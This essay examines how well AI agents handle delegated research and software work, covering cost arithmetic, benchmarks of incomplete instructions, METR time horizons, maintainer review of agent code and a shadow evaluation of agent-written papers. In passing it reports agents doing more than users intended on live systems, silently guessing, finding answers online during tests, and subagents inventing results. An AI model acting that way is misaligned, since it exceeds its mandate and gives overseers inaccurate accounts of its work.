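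Simple arithmetic shows how specifying and checking can cancel out the benefit of a capable agent. Suppose a researcher could do a job alone in H hours. Delegating it takes S hours to specify and C hours to check, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the researcher catches every failure and redoes the job by hand, the expected time is

S + C + (1 − p)H

Delegating therefore saves time when S + C is less than pH. The table applies this to two invented jobs that would each take the researcher eight hours.

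| | Clear job | Vague job |
|---|---|---|
| Time to specify | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Time to check | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Agent's success rate | 70% | 40% |
| Expected time redoing failures | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Expected total | 4.4 hours | 10.8 hours |
| Success rate needed to break even | 25% | 75% |

On average, delegating the clear job saves the researcher 3.6 hours, while delegating the vague one adds 2.8 hours. The formula leaves out the agent's working time because the researcher can do something else while the agent works. An agent that finished in a minute instead of an afternoon would deliver the result sooner, but the researcher would still spend 10.8 hours on the vague job. Even with an agent that never failed, the researcher would spend six hours on that job, compared with eight hours without delegating.

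But a fast agent can try again. If the researcher specifies the vague job once and checks one attempt after another until one succeeds, the expected time is S + C/p, or 9 hours. That is less than 10.8 hours but still longer than doing the job alone. The estimate also assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. If the first attempt failed because the researcher forgot to mention something, the others will probably fail for the same reason.

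Retrying works much better when a program does the checking, because C then falls almost to zero and the agent can make hundreds of attempts. The mathematician Scott Armstrong uses agents to translate research papers into Lean. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026), he describes giving much of the work to a cheap model that gets about 80% of it right, then having stronger models repair the rest. He can tolerate the errors because Lean rejects faulty proofs.

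Delegating takes more time when failures go undetected. Suppose the researcher's check on the clear job misses one failure in five. Six jobs in a hundred then look finished but are wrong. If each of them causes 100 hours of wasted work later, the expected time per delegated job rises from 4.4 hours to 9.9, which is longer than doing the job by hand. Kong and colleagues describe one such failure, in which the code runs without errors but implements the wrong algorithm. Fluent prose in agents' write-ups can also make unsupported claims harder to notice.

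The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. Writing a specification can clarify the researcher's thinking, and a failed attempt may contain code worth keeping, so redoing the job may take less than eight hours. An agent may also do things that the researcher could never do alone. The formula also doesn't account for the undetected mistakes that people make.

### Could agents supply what is missing?

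The numbers for the vague job are based on the assumptions that the task takes one day and that a researcher writes the whole specification alone. Better agents could make both assumptions wrong.

If agents can handle longer tasks, one specification can cover more work. Suppose the four hours went mostly on explaining the background, and the same explanation would serve for an 80-hour project that takes 10 hours to check. At the same 40% success rate, delegating would take 62 hours on average and save 18, because the explanation would take little time compared with the work the agent took over. Longer projects raise more unforeseen questions, so the specification would probably take somewhat longer to write, but it would have to take 18 hours longer to cancel the gain.

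Some tasks now need much shorter instructions. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes a developer's personal test that asks a model to reproduce the developer's old paper on evolving 3D shapes. Earlier models needed detailed, paragraph-by-paragraph instructions. Later ones could start from a link and a request to "re-implement this paper", although they still made wrong assumptions and had trouble judging the resulting shapes visually.

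Armstrong's instructions are similarly brief. To start translating a well-known theorem about fluid flow, he tells an agent in a few sentences where to find several papers with different proofs. He asks for research into which proof would be easiest to translate, an audit of that research and a detailed outline, and he invites questions before the work begins. He also reuses files he wrote earlier, which contain standard instructions for running such a project. The agents then produced about 414,000 lines of Lean in roughly 48 hours. To keep the agents on the intended theorem, the procedure fixes the most important statements in Lean early, and the agents cannot change them afterwards.

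Both examples rely on documents that already contain most of the specification. A published paper gives the method and the results to reproduce, and a theorem gives the exact statement to prove. Someone who asks whether a new training method is worth scaling up has no such document. But their company has years of code, experiment records and internal messages, and an agent could read far more of them than any new employee. It might find a failed experiment that everyone on the team had forgotten. Companies could also write more down once they knew agents would read it.

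An agent could help to write the specification. Participants in the study by Petridis and colleagues wanted an AI that questions their goals and points out ambiguities before it starts. Petridis and colleagues suggest that agents should show a rough draft of the result, make a quick test run of the whole project and check in when they reach an ambiguity or a milestone. This would help when people can recognise what they want but not describe it, because most people find it easier to correct a draft than to write one. In the example of the vague job, suppose a researcher spends one hour correcting the agent's draft instead of four writing the specification, and the agent's questions raise its success rate to 60%. The expected time then falls from 10.8 hours to 6.2, and delegating begins to save time.

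Human researchers also start with incomplete instructions. A new employee doesn't know which tests the team distrusts or what the director cares about, but learns these things over months of questions and mistakes, so nobody has to write them a perfect specification. An agent that kept a record of the corrections it received could learn the same way and share what it learned with every other copy.

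Even an agent that had read every message in the company would not know what people have yet to decide, such as how much harm to short answers is acceptable. The agent could propose a limit, and people might come to trust its proposals, but they would then be letting it choose some of the goals as well as do the work. Most other missing information looks easier to get, as long as the agent notices that it is missing and asks. *AM-Bench* found that agents seldom asked when the missing information was a constraint.

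## What do AI agents do with incomplete instructions?

*AM-Bench* measures how missing details affect agents' performance by giving them the same task twice, first with complete instructions and then with something removed, and scoring both attempts against the complete version. Of its 48 tasks, 28 come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work done by typing commands, and 20 come from Harness-Bench, which compares scaffolds on everyday computer work such as sorting email.

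GPT-5.6 Sol drafted six incomplete versions of each task, with the goal, context or constraints either unclear or missing, and the researchers reviewed them. In one task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an unclear goal, the request is to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. The version with no goal gives only the file's location and which data to avoid. In every version, an agent passes only if it submits the line count.

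Five models attempted every version three times in each of four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents finished the task and followed its rules in 76.5% of runs.

| Instructions | Finished | Finished and obeyed the rules | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal unclear | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context unclear | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
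| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints unclear | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of poor judgement. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete instructions forbid opening certain protected files. The version without constraints drops that rule and invites the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful", which directs it to those files, so a careful employee might have opened them too. The version with unclear constraints has a milder form of the same problem, since it forbids secret material but describes the protected files as part of the submission process.

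Agents did not always guess. When the goal was missing, 80% of runs ended unfinished without breaking a rule. That would be sensible if the agents had stopped to ask, but often they hadn't. For one pairing of model and scaffold, *AM-Bench* reports that only 55 of 112 such runs included a question. When the context was unclear, the same pairing consulted a misleading source in 75% of the runs examined.

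Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that asked and waited counted as a failure. *AM-Bench* estimates how much answers would have helped by assuming that runs in which the agent asked a question would have succeeded as often as runs with complete instructions. The success rate with a missing goal would then rise from 12.5% to 36.6%. With missing constraints, it would reach only 3.2%, because agents rarely noticed anything to ask about.

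The models that did best with complete instructions did worst without them.

| Model | Success, complete instructions | Success, incomplete instructions | Asked, incomplete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 17% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 14% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69% | 24% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 20% | 18% |

The scaffold strongly affected how often agents asked questions. When instructions were incomplete, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked a question in 47% of runs with the NullClaw scaffold and 3% with OpenClaw. Average success varied less, from 16% to 22% across the four scaffolds. A five-minute limit also put slow models at a disadvantage, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of its runs with incomplete instructions.

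### When someone answers

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks based on real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An AI model that knew the full requirements played the client. The agent could ask the client any number of questions, but then had to build the software without further help.

GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every test on 6% of the tasks when it had no contact with the client, 49% after it asked questions, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking questions. Asking therefore recovers much of the lost performance, at least when the client is patient and knows everything. But the instructions told the agents to ask, and even named details to ask about, so the test shows little about whether they would have noticed the gaps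 themselves.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle incomplete instructions on machine-learning tasks that resemble routine AI research. One task originally asked for a model that predicts the "count" column in data on shared bicycles. The researchers renamed the column "val_1", added an equally plausible "val_2", and asked the agent to "predict value". Nothing in the data showed which column they wanted. Across 51 tasks of this kind, five agents with nobody to ask trained on the wrong column 39–63% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random. The agents had to guess, but their final answers mentioned the doubt in at most 4% of cases, so a user would have received a working model and no sign that it predicted the wrong thing.

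GPT-5.4 chose the intended column in 71% of tasks when it could ask one question, up from 27% when it couldn't. Getting agents to ask at the right times was harder. They asked needless questions about clear tasks when prompts encouraged questions, and often guessed without asking when prompts discouraged them. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the ideal on the column tasks under the stricter prompt, asking questions in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones. But under that prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked when the missing detail was how the predictions would be scored. These models are older than the ones in *SWE-Clar*, and newer ones may be better at noticing missing details.

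A wrong guess can do more damage when the agent works on live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) gave agents routine maintenance jobs with instructions that ranged from explicit to vague. In 56–68% of the runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the user intended.

Agents can also ask a good question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task. On one benchmark, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks, compared with 40% if they never learned it. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Information about which data to use stayed useful until about halfway through. In a separate test where agents could ask at any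 point, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Too little detail and too much

Benchmark designers have to decide how much to tell the agent. Coding benchmarks usually score an agent's work with hidden tests written for a known solution. If those tests call a new function by name, an agent that writes a working function under another name fails. Several benchmarks therefore add hints taken from the known solution and its tests. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines what these hints give away.

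One of its examples is a task from Ansible, a program for configuring computers automatically. The agent has to add a function that detects a suitable locale (the computer's language and character settings). The short hint gives only the function's name, `get_best_parsable_locale`, its arguments and the new file it belongs in. The agent still has to work out how to find the available locales, which to prefer and what to do if the search fails. The full hint is thirteen times as long and specifies the command to run, the locales to prefer and the error to raise. An agent could solve the problem without a hint and still fail the test, or pass with the full hint after making hardly any decisions of its own.

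DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, with different amounts of help.

| Hint | Tasks solved, of 68 |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Names only | 15 |
| Names, locations and arguments | 20 |
| All of these plus descriptions of what the code should do | 49 |

The evidence that the descriptions give the answer away is weaker than the jump to 49 suggests. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* also reports a comparison in which the same model solved only 19 tasks using hints with the same kinds of information in a different layout. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 38 tasks without hints, 50 with the short hints, and 39 with descriptions. Each model attempted each task only once. The short hints improved the scores of all three models tested on these tasks, so some of the original failures were probably due to unlucky guesses about names.

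Real bug reports can also reveal the solution. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) found that deleting most parts of a report made little difference, but deleting a suggested fix made agents less successful.

A benchmark partly measures luck if its task instructions give too little detail, and copying if they give too much. Either problem can change the same model's score by tens of percentage points. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, after finding that some task instructions lacked necessary detail and some tests were too strict.

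### The person giving the instructions

Outside benchmarks, the amount of detail in the instructions depends on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

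Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to check, and whether the user or the agent tended to correct the other. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert by stating exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. "Verified" means that Claude judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. A typical prompt from an expert led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Being a programmer mattered much less, since in sessions that produced code, people in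 software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

The link between better instructions and better results may not be causal. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and separated software workers from others. But two sessions can match on all of these even if one user's codebase is much tidier and better tested than the other's. Experts may also choose tasks they know the agent can do.

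The measurements are also a problem, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user whose session goes smoothly has fewer chances to look confused, so success could raise the expertise rating. Experts may also run more tests, which would leave more evidence of success even if their results were no better. But the gap is similar on the looser measure of at least partial success, which doesn't require firm evidence. Novices' rate was 77%, and the others' was 91–92%. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

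Establishing cause would require assigning the instructions at random, for example by giving agents the same task with a novice's prompt and an expert's. The experiments with incomplete instructions come close to this and make it plausible that precise directions account for part of the gap between novices and experts. They don't show how much of it comes from what experts do later, such as noticing a wrong result.

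### When nobody has the missing information

In AI research, too, somebody has much of the information that an agent lacks, such as which tests the contract team distrusts. An agent that picked one of those tests without telling anyone would make the same kind of mistake as the agents that trained on the wrong column, and a researcher who knew the field would be more likely to catch it.

But an agent can't learn a requirement by asking, even at the right time, if nobody has decided it yet, such as how much harm to short answers is acceptable. None of these tests shows how agents handle such gaps, because each is scored against requirements fixed before the agent started.

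*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 real codebases containing 4,068 known bugs and asked them to find and fix as many as possible, without describing any. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7%. On 20 of the codebases, the researchers also tested the effect of giving more information. A list of the files that needed changes raised the model's score to 11.0%, and the exact lines raised it to 19.2%. With the original bug reports, it fixed 75.3%. The agent could fix most of these bugs when told what was wrong, but knowing only where to look helped much less.

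The 4.7% probably understates what the agent achieved, since it earned no credit for fixing real bugs that weren't on the list. Finding a bug is also easier to define than finding a research question. Lieret and colleagues kept only bugs that an agent could recognise from the codebase, for instance from documentation of the correct behaviour. The contract team has no document showing how a better training method would behave, or that one exists.

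## What do benchmarks of AI research measure, and what do they leave out?

If a benchmark designer gave several agents the complaint about long contracts, one might change the training data, another might rewrite the company's tests, and a third might argue that a different fault matters more. No fixed procedure could rank the three responses. To turn the contract project into a benchmark, the designer has to make it a task with a score, and each step removes something that makes research difficult.

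METR's RE-Bench (2024) is an early example of such a benchmark. Each of its seven tasks gives the agent a working solution to improve and a function that scores the result. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks from published research and gives agents no starting code.

| | RE-Bench | AIRS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 7 | 20, from 17 machine-learning papers |
| Starting point | A working solution and a scoring function | A problem, a dataset and a metric |
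| Computing power | One to six H100 chips | One H200 chip |
| Length | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| Comparison | 71 attempts by people | The best published result |

In one AIRS-Bench task, an agent writes code to train a model that predicts how closely related two sentences are, using a dataset of sentence pairs called SICK. The agent submits the model's predictions, which are scored by Spearman correlation, a measure of how well the model's ranking of the pairs agrees with people's. A program compares the score with the best published result, 0.854. Agents beat the published result on 4 of the benchmark's 20 tasks, but the models tested, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are far behind current ones.

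### Turning the contract project into a task

A benchmark's designer chooses the problem, so an agent never has to decide what to work on, whereas the contract team had to choose which fault to work on. Lupidi and colleagues took their first list of tasks from public leaderboards, so other researchers had already decided that these problems were worth competing on. Agents still have to form hypotheses, but only about how to raise a score that somebody else chose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and largely leave out generating ideas and deciding which to pursue.

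Next, the designer has to turn the goal into a number. The designer might use the share of correct answers to 200 questions about 40 contracts, and rule that the score on short questions may fall by at most one point. This rule settles how much harm to short answers is acceptable, which the team could not decide until it saw the results. Using a fixed test also removes one of the team's possible explanations, that the model was fine and the test was faulty, because an agent gets no credit for showing that the benchmark's test is wrong.

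The task also has to finish quickly on affordable machines. With a few chips and a day, an agent can train small models, look at the scores and try again many times. The benchmark tests how well agents use this quick, inexpensive feedback. The contract team could not check its result at full scale this way, and the hardest decision in its project was what to do without that feedback.

To be fair to every agent, a benchmark's designer includes everything the task requires and leaves out the rest of the company's code. Real training code is large, many people change it, and some of the reasons behind it exist only in their memories. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this knowledge helps on a small set of METR's own coding jobs. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents did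 about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. To predict how well agents will do, we may therefore need to count an hour of a maintainer's work as a day or more.

Finally, the agent works alone and has chips reserved for it. It never has to persuade another team to give up computing time, notice that a colleague is running nearly the same experiment, or change its plan when the company's priorities change.

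These choices make sense for comparing models. Without them, one agent might score higher only because it got more chips or a more generous judge. But they all make the task easier to specify and check than the original project, so high scores provide the least evidence about the work people still do.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Scores of 60% on one benchmark and 30% on another are weak evidence of how capable a model is, because the tasks may differ in difficulty. METR's time horizon puts results on a more familiar scale by measuring the length of task an AI completes with a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes.

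Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, including the seven from RE-Bench. The shortest took people about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Agents attempted each task about eight times. When a task had a continuous score, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance. For RE-Bench, this was the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

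For each agent, they fitted a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the probability of success is one half. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If β is 0.86, a typical value for these models, the curve gives o3 an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a nine-hour one. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

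METR (2026) published a note in January to correct some common misreadings of these figures. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours, not to how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean that people can delegate any job shorter than four hours, because some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated, because a better agent may need help less often but fail in more complicated ways.

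Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a mouse.

An AI's success rate can vary widely even among software tasks of the same length, which an average does not show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone choosing what to delegate could not tell from a task's length which third it belonged to. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because the calculation ignores this variation in difficulty.

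### Messiness

Messiness, meaning the features of real work that benchmark tasks usually lack, could be one difference between the tasks agents complete and those they don't. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such features and scored the longer tasks by how many each had. The features include limited resources, a new situation, surroundings that change while the agent works, a need to look for information the agent wasn't given, and the possibility of making a mistake that can't be undone.

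Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. In the failed runs the researchers read, agents seemed to struggle when they lacked clear feedback or had to find information themselves.

The range of messiness was narrow. The original time-horizon tasks average about 3.7 out of 16. TasteVal, a 2026 benchmark of research judgement, averages 7.5, although its makers assigned that score themselves and had an interest in showing that their tasks were realistic. The contract project would score higher than most of the original tasks because the team had limited chips, no agreed score and a need to seek information from colleagues, and a large training run on the wrong data would waste money. Comparing fairly clean tasks with slightly messier ones gives little evidence about projects like this.

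### Does a passing score mean usable work?

A program can check whether code gives the right answers, but people who maintain software also want code that others can understand and change. METR has twice compared the two standards.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reports how an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, and the original programmer had written 26 tests for it. The agent passed all of a task's tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

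METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's code changes, one per job. None was ready to merge into the project's shared code. Only four had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of those four also had missing or poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. The sample was small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves.

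A larger study by METR (2026), published in March, had four maintainers review 296 changes written by five models, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for faulty tasks. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. The projects had accepted all 47 years earlier, but the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

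Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower on average under human review than under automatic testing. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to fix the problem or broke something else.

The models studied date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions or a round of feedback could fix many of the faults, so the study does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. But the tests did not check everything the maintainers wanted, so an estimate of how much finished work an agent would deliver, based on the benchmark score, would have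 been far too high.

Automatic scores can also be too low. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench were so strict that they rejected correct solutions. But when METR's maintainers checked rejected changes for 27 problems, they found an acceptable change for only one problem, so excessive strictness did not offset the leniency in that sample.

### A delay or a growing gap

Lower scores on realistic work could mean that automation lags behind benchmark progress by a fixed time or by a growing one, depending on how fast agents improve at realistic work. Suppose agents' time horizon is ten times shorter on messy work than on benchmark tasks, and both horizons double every four months. Agents would then reach any given horizon on messy work about 13 months later than on benchmarks. If the horizon on messy work instead doubled every eight months, the tenfold gap would grow to 80-fold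 within two years. Today's gap is the same in both cases, so measuring it once can't show which one is happening.

Kwa and colleagues split their tasks into a messier and a less messy group and found that success rose at a similar rate in both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This is evidence that messiness delays progress rather than stopping it, but a program scored every task, so neither group included work with no agreed measure of success.

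The study with maintainers is weak evidence of the opposite. Models' scores rose more slowly under human review than under automatic testing, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is compatible with no difference. On one of the three projects, scores rose faster under human review.

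*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate for OpenAI's models was 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work. For Google, it was 41 times as long. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that the internal horizon trailed the benchmark estimate by about 18 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

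This comparison with real research is more direct than any of the others, but it is hard to interpret. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from an index of other scores, the companies may define tasks and success differently from METR, and four months is a short time to measure a trend. The evidence that the gap is large is much stronger than the evidence that it is growing. It is still unclear whether agents will take over messy work a year or two after they master the benchmarks, or much later.

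### Known answers and exhausted tests

Benchmarks also become less reliable over time. Contamination occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's answers, usually in its training data, so its score may partly reflect memory. AIRS-Bench uses results published between 2020 and 2025, so a model trained later may have read how the best method works, even if it has never seen the benchmark. Agents can also find answers during a test. In METR's 2025 comparison, some agents found the original programmer's solution online, and METR excluded those runs.

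Practice on similar tasks can raise a model's benchmark score even if the model has never seen the answers. AI companies train models on many tasks that a program can score, and reward successful attempts. METR pointed out in a January note that any automatically scored benchmark task could also be used for training. To avoid overestimating what models can do in real work, a benchmark designer would have to make scorable tasks more realistic than the ones companies train on, which is difficult.

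A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly every task, so it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI no longer evaluates its models on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed". METR's tasks came close to saturation. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, partly because few tasks were long enough to challenge it. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

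Adding harder tasks helps, but it can change what the benchmark measures. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend.

METR reported results on a set of much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, wrote that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months.

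METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, a task that no program could score. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models could do a week of well-specified work, so their longer time horizon had not come with this kind of judgement. Designing a useful test is similar to what the contract team had to do when it wondered whether its own tests were at fault.

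### Direction and distance

Benchmarks can still help track progress, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that they lack a good scale for measuring how much better one model is than another. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but ten points on a benchmark may be easy to gain near the middle and very hard to gain near the top. If three models score 40%, 60% and 80%, the third is probably the best and the first the worst, but the scores don't show that the two gaps in capability are equal.

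Time horizon has a more meaningful unit, but equal proportional increases in it are still not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

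The pace of improvement is easier to establish than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. The horizons could be 2.3 times longer or shorter if the human times were consistently off by as much as individuals differ from one another, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

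Scores also tend to rise together. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, although the time horizons started from very different levels. This makes it less likely that progress on research benchmarks comes only from tricks that work on one set of tasks. When models' scores are close, their ranking can still depend on how their work is judged. In the study with maintainers, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality.

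A model that improves on many benchmarks at once has probably also improved at untested research tasks. But most of these benchmarks are scored automatically, and companies train their models on tasks that can be scored the same way. The scores could therefore rise together without a matching improvement in work that can't be scored automatically. A more direct test would give agents a whole research question and ask experts to judge the result.

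## Can AI agents carry an open-ended research project to a result?

One way to test whether an AI can do open-ended research is to have it write a paper and submit it to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why an acceptance proves little. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first one accepted. A developer can also generate many papers with little effort, submit them all, and report only the successes.

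In August 2026 they published an alternative they call a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote it grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

### Two questions and six days

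The first question came from a team that included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute. Training can make a language model more formal, cheerful or cautious by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The team asked whether such traits behave like directions in a space, so that people could measure, combine and use them to control a model's personality. The agent also had to test whether the traits affected some behaviour it had not trained the model on.

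The second question, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his coauthors, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new records differ from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the right answers for the new records and make use of a feature specific to this type of model.

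The authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw. It had $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for chips, its own computer and full web access. It could start subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it, and could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services. Agents had five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

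Both papers failed.

| | Personality traits | Alarm for TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |

### The engineering worked

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. People stepped in to patch a bug in OpenClaw, supply passwords and similar details, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 coauthors expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve.

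The agents also reported their results honestly, as far as the researchers could tell from the logs and code. The personality agent compared its method with a rival one on equal terms, found that the result overturned its main claim, and withdrew it. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

Both reviewers were impressed by the literature surveys and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The projects had reasonable ideas and working code, but went wrong in the steps between the two.

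### Where the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure in the logs. One was poor judgement about what counts as good evidence. The personality agent picked its five main traits by hand and measured them mostly by counting words from a list for each trait. Training a model on cheerful text will raise the count of cheerful words in its output even if the model has only picked up some vocabulary. Africa called the measure "weak and potentially circular".

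The TabPFN agent had a similar problem. It recommended an alarm based on how confident the model was in its predictions, and tested it mostly on data it had altered artificially. Given a harmful change and a harmless one, the alarm rated the harmful one as more alarming 76% of the time for artificial changes and 60% for real ones. Random guessing would score 50%. Nguyen also pointed out that other researchers had already published essentially the same method.

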